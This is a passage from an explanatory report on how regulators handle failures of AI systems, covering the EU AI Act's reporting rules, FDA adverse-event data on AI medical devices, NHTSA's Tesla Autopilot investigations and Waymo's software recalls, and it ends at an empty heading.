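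Companies may not have to report anything under the Act yet. The duty is in Article 73, which binds only providers of high-risk systems and, according to the European Union's *Article 73*, applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law postponed most of the rules on such systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that control access to public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The delay covers only Chapter III, so Article 73 kept its original date. But according to the European Union's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the delay includes nearly all of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The most likely reading is that in December 2026 Article 73 is in force but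 applies to almost no systems.

Guidance on how to look for a decline will also take time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a definition in 2024 so that governments could count AI incidents in the same way. It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including harm to health and breaches of human rights. Its wording is the widest of the four because it includes harm from ordinary use. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The European Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD's incident monitor and reporting framework. But nobody has to report incidents under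 the definition, and the monitor gathers its cases from the news, where one radiology department's missed clots would rarely appear.

| Rule | If the radiologist catches every clot | If a patient dies | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rule | Reportable if the drop is a malfunction likely to cause serious harm | Reportable | The manufacturer; for the death, also the hospital |
| EU device regulation | Reportable if a miss might have led to serious harm, or as a trend | Reportable, unless such misses are a documented side-effect | The manufacturer |
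| EU AI Act, once it applies | Reportable only if the decline breached fundamental rights | The same | The provider |
| OECD definition | A hazard | An incident | Nobody |

The hospital has most of the evidence, because it knows when it changed its scanners and which patients turned out to have clots. Yet under the US rule, hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries. A radiologist who notices that the software has become worse need not tell the FDA or the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report malfunctions, but it learns of one like this only if a customer complains or shares data. No reporting rule requires hospitals to check their own patients' records, which is how the University of Michigan found the weaknesses of the Epic sepsis model.

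### What reaches the FDA

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices with MAUDE, the agency's database of adverse event reports, in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Their data cover 823 devices and 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Manufacturers and others filed 91% of these reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports on devices without AI. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These counts do not show that the two products were unsafe, because MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, and a conscientious manufacturer may report more.

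Most AI devices do not appear in the database. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 adverse events involving only 36 of 691 devices, and 458 of those events were malfunctions. The other 655 devices may have worked well, or nobody may have noticed or reported their mistakes.

The reports that do arrive often lack the details needed to detect distribution shift. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the event's location and 32% gave no date. An investigator could not use these reports to check whether missed clots had become more common at hospitals with new scanners. The standard codes for device problems also use one top-level code for both conventional programs and AI systems, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), so a programming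 mistake and a learned one can look the same.

An earlier review, which Babic and colleagues cite, covered 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021. Two reviewers read each report and classified its cause and consequences. Problems getting data into the device accounted for 82% of the events. Many of these problems were mechanical, such as scanner arms that moved without a command. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 25 events were mainly due to an algorithm's wrong result. Mistakes in using a device caused 7% of events, but 56% of those harmed a patient, compared with 13% of events caused by the device itself.

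Five of the reports were about people who had a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks, a limit given on its label, so the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. The reports still reached the FDA. A rule limited to malfunctions might have excluded them, and the FDA would then not have learned that customers took "normal" to mean their hearts were fine.

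### How widely to read "perform as intended"

Babic and colleagues argue that the US system suits AI devices poorly because many of their problems show up only across a group of patients. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient doesn't have it. That case alone doesn't show a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no individual report would show it. They conclude that the FDA's system currently offers no way to report a change in the relation between a device's inputs and the right answers.

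This seems too strong as a reading of the law. A device that is right 30% of the time when it should be right 80% of the time is not performing as intended, and nothing in the definition of malfunction limits it to one patient. If a manufacturer becomes aware from a trend analysis that reportable events call for urgent action, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to report within five working days.

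Reporting practice partly supports the wide reading. Of the 319 reports on the microbe machine, 316 were filed as malfunctions, and most described a misidentified microbe. Babic and colleagues trace many of these errors to gaps in the machine's library of known microbes. Reporters therefore called wrong answers malfunctions even when nothing had broken. They also used the word for users' mistakes, such as putting an expired test strip in the glucose monitor, so the label is little help in identifying the cause.

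But those reports describe single wrong answers that somebody noticed. Neither review gives an example of a manufacturer reporting that its device had become less accurate across many patients, as the scan reader did. The wide reading is legally sound, but there is little sign that it gets this kind of failure reported to the FDA.

Treating every wrong answer as a malfunction would not be a good remedy. Even performing as labeled, the scan reader would miss 2,400 clots a year across 50 hospitals. The manufacturer would have to investigate each one it reported, and the FDA would receive thousands of reports about a product that had not changed. The EU's trend rule avoids this because it applies when errors become more frequent. Whether the original error rate was acceptable is a separate question for the law of defects.

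The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* describes these reports as one of several sources of information about devices after sale. Babic and colleagues propose adding another, in which manufacturers would report every three months on any substantial change in their training data or in the conditions of use. They accept that conditions can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. A hospital might replace its scanners, for example. The proposal would work better if hospitals also had to tell the manufacturer when they did this, and to send it a monthly count of the clots that the radiologist found and the software missed.

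## US vehicle defect law and the two Tesla Autopilot findings

In the United States, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, usually called the Safety Act, defines "defect" to include any defect in "performance, construction, components, or materials". A car can therefore be defective because of how it performs, even if every component is sound. If a car is defective, the manufacturer must notify owners and repair the problem for free.

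NHTSA has investigated Tesla's Autopilot twice under this law. It closed the first investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. The second led Tesla to recall 2,031,220 cars in December 2023.

### Broken wheels on overloaded trucks

The leading case on the meaning of "defect" is about truck wheels. In the early 1960s General Motors (GM) sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with three-piece wheels. Many owners put campers on the trucks, and some of the wheels broke. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels, and a statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 by contacting every owner known to have had a failure. GM replied that owners had overloaded the trucks.

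In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*, the government argued that a large number of failures is a defect whatever the cause, while GM wanted to count only failures that happened within its trucks' stated weight limits. Judge Leventhal rejected both positions. Under his test, a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, which includes any abuse by owners that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Failures caused by normal wear or by gross abuse, such as loading one of the trucks to 12,000 pounds, do not count.

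A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial. Even 1,503 breakages would have been less than 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels GM had installed. Courts also consider how often comparable parts fail and how much safety depends on the part. The government does not have to explain why the part fails. Once it shows enough failures that age and wear do not explain, the court presumes that they happened in normal use, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. A federal trial court restated this rule in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987).

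The cause still matters as a defence, which is why GM won the appeal. Some of the owners' statements described very heavy loads, so Leventhal sent the case back for a possible trial. GM's position there would not have been strong. A plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700, and a Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper. Leventhal held that what counts as foreseeable depends partly on what owners have learned from the manufacturer about their vehicle. He did not accept GM's letters warning owners about overloading as a defence, because GM had blamed certain uses in them without admitting that the wheels had a defect.

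He kept this test separate from the law of damages, which juries have since applied to Autopilot crashes. The Safety Act is meant to prevent accidents, so a recall does not require anyone to be at fault.

The test is harder to apply to a learned system than to a wheel. Suppose a manufacturer sells cars in Maine whose detector was trained without any examples of moose, and 40 of them hit moose without braking. NHTSA would not have to show that the training data lacked moose, or find the weights responsible. But while a wheel that breaks has obviously failed, a detector that misses a moose has failed only if people could expect it to detect one. The Act does not define what people can expect. NHTSA might look at other manufacturers' cars, the maker's claims or the way people actually drive, and the outcome can depend on which it chooses.

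### What counts as equipment, and when a known cause is enough

In September 2016, NHTSA (2016) published guidance on how the Safety Act applies to automated driving. It treats software, including the "programs, instructions, code, and data" that operate a computer, as vehicle equipment. A file of trained weights fits this description. The training photographs probably fall outside it because the car doesn't use them while driving, but NHTSA could still cite a gap in them as the cause of a problem with the weights.

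Under the guidance, software also counts as defective once engineers know the root cause of a hazard in it, even if it has never failed on the road. For example, a manufacturer whose own tests showed that its detector missed moose could not wait for the first collision before acting.

The law separately requires that the defect create an unreasonable risk to safety. Without this requirement, a literal reading of the definition would make nearly every driver-assistance system defective, since all of them have known limits that could injure someone. NHTSA generally considers a risk unreasonable if the defect will probably lead to a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths. For very dangerous hazards, such as engine fires, courts have accepted an "exceedingly small" number of injuries as enough. In *Wheels*, Leventhal traced the word "unreasonable" to a commonsense balance between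 safety and cost.

### The Florida crash and the 2017 finding

The Tesla that hit a trailer near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 was travelling on a dry road in clear weather. The driver had set the car's speed to 74 miles per hour less than two minutes before the crash. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the first investigation, he should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at that speed. He did not brake or steer, and the car did not brake either.

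The Tesla's emergency braking worked only if the camera and the radar both detected something to avoid. The camera's software had learned to recognise vehicles from behind, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The trailer was side-on and crossing the car's path. NHTSA therefore had a good explanation of why the car had not braked.

NHTSA still found no defect, because it judged the Tesla by what other cars could do. It asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their products, and none had designed emergency braking to handle crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to an artificial vehicle that crossed its path. NHTSA concluded that braking for crossing traffic was outside the system's expected capabilities.

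Comparing similar products is reasonable, and *Wheels* allows it, but the comparison can show only that a car is worse than the others. If every manufacturer trains its detectors mainly on the rear ends of vehicles, all of their cars may miss the side of a trailer, and the comparison will not reveal the problem.

NHTSA also considered driver misuse, citing *Wheels* on foreseeable abuse and ordering Tesla to disclose which kinds of misuse its engineers had considered. The engineers had anticipated that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep, or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. NHTSA described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable" and wrote that manufacturers must design "with the inattentive driver in mind". The 2017 analysis therefore already included the idea behind the 2023 recall, but NHTSA judged at the time that Tesla had dealt with the risk.

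That judgment looks generous, because the car's alerts escalated slowly. Tesla warned drivers in the manual and each time they switched on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The car checked that the driver was holding the steering wheel by measuring small turning forces on it. If it detected no hands or other sign of engagement for long enough, it showed a visual alert. It sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a stronger one 10 seconds after that, and began to slow down after another five seconds. Even if the visual alert had appeared just as the truck came into view in Florida, the first chime would have sounded about eight seconds after the crash. In September 2016 Tesla changed the timing and began locking drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they ignored the alerts.

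The manual also limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it anywhere. NHTSA's list of points for designers to consider included restricting a system on roads it was not meant for. The agency accepted Tesla's approach largely because Tesla had thought about misuse and tested its solutions. The NTSB, the accident board, put more weight on the design when it examined the same crash. NHTSA did not report any measurement of whether the safeguards kept Tesla drivers attentive, and its only figures for Autopilot's overall safety on the road were crash rates.

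### Did crashes fall by 40%?

NHTSA reported that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag had dropped by almost 40% after the cars received Autosteer, but it did not publish the data behind this claim. According to Claims Journal (2019), Quality Control Systems, a research company that had criticised NHTSA before, sued for the data and obtained them in November 2018.

Quality Control Systems' *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs NHTSA's calculation. NHTSA counted 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million miles, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million, a drop of 39%. However, for most of the cars, the data did not include the mileage at which Tesla had installed Autosteer.

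| What the data recorded about installation | Cars | Airbag deployments before | Miles counted before | Airbag deployments after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| One reading before and one after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only a reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Nothing, so NHTSA assumed installation before sale | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

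In the last two groups, NHTSA counted 18 airbag deployments before Autosteer was installed but no miles. Leaving out only those 18 deployments reduces the drop in the crash rate from 39% to 22%. NHTSA also left out about 58 million miles that cars in the second group drove between their two mileage readings. The crash rate in that group rose by about 60% after installation if all those miles came before it, and fell by more than 75% if they all came after.

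Only the first group had complete figures, and its crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The increase does not show that Autosteer caused crashes. The group contained only 13% of the cars, and Quality Control Systems said it could not judge how reliable the data were. Its statistical model also gave the odd result that cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed. Some of the earlier miles predated other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, so even perfect mileage records would not have isolated the effect of Autosteer. A better comparison would have included Teslas of the same model years that never received Autopilot, but NHTSA had not requested data on them.

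NHTSA's rates also covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. Tesla cited the 40% figure after another fatal crash in March 2018. That May, NHTSA called its calculation a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The 2017 report's conclusion does not mention the figure, so the finding of no defect does not depend on it. Without the figure, though, the report has little evidence that Tesla's safeguards worked.

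### The second investigation

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It later widened its review to 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary, excludes 489 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or there was too little information.

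Of the other 467 crashes, 145 occurred when the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer, while the cruise control stayed on. In the remaining 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. These frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators were able to use video and data from the cars to estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators identified the driver's response, the driver had not braked at all or had braked less than a second before the crash.

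Yet these drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. A hand resting on the wheel can meet a requirement based on turning force even if the driver is looking away from the road. Their compliance is stronger evidence than anything in the 2017 report because it concerns whether the safeguard worked rather than whether Tesla had considered the risk.

One of the crashes closely resembled the one in Florida. In July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, and someone died. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

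This time NHTSA also compared how different manufacturers keep drivers involved. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and could be used widely. Autosteer resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, an issue it had treated as outside the scope of the first investigation.

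NHTSA studied only crashes, so its analysis left out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. Its figures therefore don't measure how often people using Autopilot stopped paying attention, or whether they crashed more than people who drove without it. Comparing crash counts across manufacturers would not have settled this either, because Tesla receives data from its cars automatically, while most of its competitors rely mainly on customers to report crashes. Tesla's data is also incomplete. It mostly covers crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA acknowledged these problems and relied on the details of individual crashes as well as the number of crashes.

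The 211 frontal crashes, about one for every 9,600 cars, do not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. That matters less under *Wheels*, because the government needs to show only a non-trivial number of failures in foreseeable use. Failure rates for comparable products are relevant, but a defect finding does not require them.

### A recall that Tesla disputed

NHTSA discussed its tentative conclusions with Tesla in late 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It lists every earlier version of Autosteer and estimates that 100% of the recalled cars have the defect. The field for the cause contains only the code for "not reported".

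Tesla agreed to the description of the defect but said that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. When NHTSA closed the case four months later, it wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion".

As a result, no court has decided whether Autopilot was defective under the *Wheels* test. If Tesla had refused to recall the cars, NHTSA would have had to consider its objections, order a recall and, if Tesla still refused, prove the defect in federal court. Tesla could have argued there that drivers who ignored repeated warnings were guilty of gross abuse. That argument would probably have been hard to win, since Tesla's engineers had foreseen that drivers might stop paying attention.

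The recall concerned the controls meant to keep the driver engaged, not the car's learned perception. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA identified the defect as a failure to recognise a trailer or a parked fire engine. NHTSA took the limits of detection as given and attributed severe crashes to the car meeting something beyond those limits while the driver was not engaged. In the terms of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, the detector had a functional insufficiency, and Tesla responded by adding more controls on the driver.

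This is a practical approach because nobody can train a detector to recognise everything. But it helps drivers less when they have little warning. In eight of the 109 frontal crashes, the hazard had been visible for less than two seconds. NHTSA suggested that an attentive driver might only have made such a crash less severe.

### Whether the remedy works

Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

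- larger and higher alerts on the screen in two models;
- closer monitoring just after a driver switches on Autopilot;
- stricter checks near traffic controls away from highways;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the checks;
- an optional setting under which overriding the steering also switches off cruise control, so that the driver notices.

None of these improves the car's ability to detect obstacles. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

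On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the second investigation, NHTSA opened an inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy was adequate. The opening summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), mentions 20 crashes, nine of them frontal, in cars that already had the update. In tests with the camera covered, NHTSA could not find that the update changed when driver warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain why the recall did not include other updates it had released to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes.

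The 20 crashes do not show whether the remedy worked. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall would be fewer than five a month, but cars received the remedy at different times and the count of 20 was preliminary. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, which would allow a much better comparison than the one NHTSA published in 2017. The inquiry appears to be still open as of December 2026.

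### What changed between the findings

The legal test was the same in both investigations. NHTSA applied the idea of foreseeable misuse each time, citing *Wheels* in 2017. One difference was the amount of evidence. The first investigation covered 43,781 cars and began less than a year after Autosteer became available. If those cars had crashed as often as the cars in the second investigation, they would have had only about five frontal crashes, and probably fewer because they had spent less time on the road. NHTSA could easily have missed a pattern in so few cases.

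The comparison with other manufacturers also changed. In 2017, NHTSA mainly asked whether other cars would have braked for the trailer. They would not have, so Tesla looked normal. In the second investigation, Tesla looked unusual because NHTSA compared what cars did to keep their drivers involved and found that other cars did more.

NHTSA also defined the system differently in the two investigations. In 2017 it examined the car's braking and Tesla's measures against misuse separately, and accepted both. By 2024 it had considered how they worked together, and it faulted the mismatch between a capable system and weak checks on the driver. Checks that are adequate for simple cruise control may be too weak for a car that also steers well enough for the driver to stop watching the road. Leveson's method is designed to find this kind of unsafe interaction.

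Where a driver has to supervise, this approach lets NHTSA find a defect without deciding how well the detector should have performed. More recently, NHTSA has also begun to look at perception. In spring 2026, it upgraded an investigation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. According to heise's *Tesla's remote control function*, the agency's concerns include how the system performs in limited visibility and whether it warns drivers adequately.

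## Recalls of driving behaviour

Tesla could respond to NHTSA's concerns about Autopilot by monitoring the driver more closely. A robotaxi has no driver, so if its software drives badly, the manufacturer has to change how or where the car drives. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs thousands of robotaxis in US cities. Between February 2024 and November 2026, it filed at least eight recalls over how its cars drove, none of which concerned a worn or badly made part.

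### A form designed for parts

A manufacturer reports a recall to NHTSA on a form called a Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. The form has fields for the part number, the supplier, the production dates, the estimated percentage of units with the defect, and the cause. These fields suit a defect like a bad batch of axles. The manufacturer might report that 2% of 50,000 cars have a cracked axle weld, that one supplier made all the bad axles in March, and that a misaligned welding robot caused the cracks.

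Waymo's answers fit the form less well. In each of six recalls filed between February 2024 and June 2026, it put the share of defective cars at 100% and either left the cause blank or entered "NR", for "not reported". Tesla had done the same in its Autopilot recall. The 100% means only that every recalled car ran the affected software, but it is easy to misread. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* attributed the estimate of a "100% defect rate" to regulators, but the estimate was Waymo's own. The chronology in Waymo's filing for that recall describes a single car that drove into floodwater.

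Other fields on the recall form are just as awkward. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo reported that its cars had passed stopped school buses, gives "production dates" from 20 August to 5 November 2025, which are the release dates of two software versions. NHTSA lists a later recall, over cars that entered freeway construction zones, under the electrical system. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no customers to notify, and in five of the eight recalls it had finished updating the software before it filed the report. The report then serves mainly as a public record of what went wrong, so leaving out the cause matters more.

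None of the six reports mentions a neural network, training data or retraining. A driving system usually combines trained models with rules that programmers wrote. Waymo's use of words such as "predicted" and "score" suggests a trained model, because developers commonly train models to predict and score things, but a programmer can also write a formula that does either. People outside the company can therefore rarely say with confidence whether a recall concerned a failure as trained or an ordinary programming mistake.

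### How the cars came to pass school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such a bus but then drove on too early. Waymo attributed this to two features of its software. One, which had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, made the cars avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, introduced in the 20 August release. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

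As an invented example, suppose the car moves out of the way whenever the software puts the chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle above 50%. For a school bus standing with its lights flashing, the old prediction method gives 20%, so the car waits. The new method gives 60%, so the car leaves, although nobody has changed the rule about moving out of the way. The new method might still be more accurate on average, and a test of its predictions alone might have shown only an improvement. Leveson's method is meant to anticipate accidents like this.

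Engineers could repair the imaginary car in at least three ways. They could correct the prediction for school buses, perhaps by retraining a model. They could raise the 50% to 70%, but the car would then be slower to get out of the way of an ambulance. Or they could leave both alone and require the car to stay put while a school bus's lights are flashing. Waymo's description of its remedy sounds most like the third option. It told NHTSA that the new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over remaining stationary for a school bus. If that is all Waymo changed, the software may still wrongly predict that the bus driver wants to get past, but the error would do no harm as long as the car recognises the lights or the stop arm.

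### From the first bus to the recall

The first event that Waymo later traced to this behaviour took place on 22 September 2025, soon after the company deployed the release widely. A car slowed to five miles per hour for a school bus, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. In October its engineers investigated an increase in such events, identified the behaviour and wrote a software change.

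Waymo's chronology leaves out the federal investigation, which NHTSA opened on 17 October because of media reports. NHTSA described the problem as "traffic safety violations". On 30 October a Waymo committee decided to send out the software change without waiting for the next regular release, and by 17 November every affected car had it. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

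Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The next day NHTSA sent Waymo questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, about its cars' behaviour around school buses and their ability to follow school bus traffic laws. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed it, for 3,067 cars, on 10 December.

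Waymo did not report how often human drivers pass school buses or how its cars compared. The comparison would not have settled whether the software had a defect, though it seems relevant, since a company whose cars passed buses less often than people do might argue that they made the roads safer. Under the *Wheels* test, courts may consider how often comparable products fail, but a human driver is not a product. Waymo had also put the same behaviour into its whole driverless fleet with one release, whereas a human driver who passes a bus breaks the law in only one car. The board recalled the software regardless of how the rates compared.

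Waymo had made similar arguments before. In December 2023 one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that the software might have "incorrectly predicted the future motion" of the towed truck, and called the situation exceptionally rare. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five days before agreeing to file. The situation was no doubt rare, but the second collision shows why rarity is less reassuring when every car has the same software, since two human drivers would probably not have misjudged the same truck in the same way.

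### Detection, prediction and priorities

The cars in the school-bus recall seem to have detected the bus, since they slowed or stopped for it. Other recalls involved different steps between the sensors and the wheels, and Waymo described some of these recalls much more precisely than others.

The most exact account concerns a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley, which a Waymo car hit at low speed in May 2024 while pulling over. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

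- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between the pole and the surface it could drive on;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo did not define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do, so that a car can drive over a plastic bag but still avoid a post. If so, the software treated a utility pole as fairly harmless. Waymo also wrote that it was updating its maps to make sure they met its specifications near poles, which suggests that the map of the alley had not met them. That would make the map error a malfunction, while the low score may have been what the perception system had learned to give. Waymo updated both the software and the map under the same recall.

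The account of a May 2025 recall is much vaguer. Waymo's cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers in 7 collisions that NHTSA cited and 9 more that Waymo reported to it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, which together cover nearly everything a driving system does. The cars may have failed to detect thin chains, or detected them but misjudged how solid they were. An engineer at another company would learn little from the recall about which problem to check for.

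On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car drove on at reduced speed. Slowing down is a sensible response to shallow water, but Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because, on faster roads, they might also slow for deep water without stopping.

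Waymo gave two explanations for the behaviour that led to its construction-zone recall of June 2026. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones without recognising the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that cars could enter such zones because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because they did not notice the zone, or for both reasons. Better perception would help a car that does not recognise the cones, but not one that recognises them and swerves into the closed lane to avoid a truck, which needs a different order of priorities. A reader cannot tell from Waymo's explanation how many of the seven cars had each problem.

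Waymo stopped unrestricted freeway driving in May until it could identify and address the "root causes". The first version of its report, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, gave no cause and only outlined the remedy. By the amended version of 2 July, the cars were back on the freeways, so Waymo presumably believed that it had found the causes. The amended version described the remedy in some detail, with better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them and lower speeds inside them, but it still left the field for the cause blank.

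### Limits on where the cars drive

A manufacturer can use a software update to change what a car does in a given situation, or it can keep the car out of that situation, as Waymo first did with floods. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It called this an interim remedy while it developed a final one. NHTSA told the company to send an amended report describing the final remedy, as the regulation requires.

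An operating limit works quickly, and Waymo can impose one without knowing whether the fault lay in a trained model, a threshold or a rule. But Waymo has to foresee the flood. Weather controls would not keep cars away from a burst water main on a dry day, and a car that met the water would still slow down and drive in. The limit also changes the system's official scope. Once Waymo has excluded roads with a high risk of flooding, it can say that a car in deep water on one of them was outside its limits, even though the software that drove it in has not changed.

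How much a limit disrupts service also matters. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. School districts cover most of a city, so the request was much more restrictive than avoiding flooded roads. A narrower limit, such as avoiding streets near schools while buses are running, would have allowed time to check that the fix worked.

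After Waymo lifted its limit on freeway driving, some of its cars drove into closed lanes. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June 2026 and finished updating its cars on 29 June. *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes the company as having identified "an area of improvement". *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight Waymo cars were involved in incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction.

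California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall, 26E086, for 4,488 cars. It was still working on a remedy, and the cars were to stay off freeways until it had one. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, and that a collision followed. As in the school-bus cases, the car responded correctly at first and then stopped doing so. A person who has seen an officer signal "stop" remembers it when a truck passes between them. Waymo finished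 the update for this recall on 6 November, but it is not clear from published accounts whether the update gave the software a longer memory of the officer or changed something else.

| Filed | What the cars did | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hit a pickup under tow | 444 | Software, before filing |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole | 672 | Software and map, before filing |
| May 2025 | Hit chains and gates | 1,212 | Software, more than four months before filing |
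| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software, before filing |
| May 2026 | Drove into floodwater | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving, then software |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for hand signals | About 4,488 | Software, before filing |

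### Whether the school-bus fix worked

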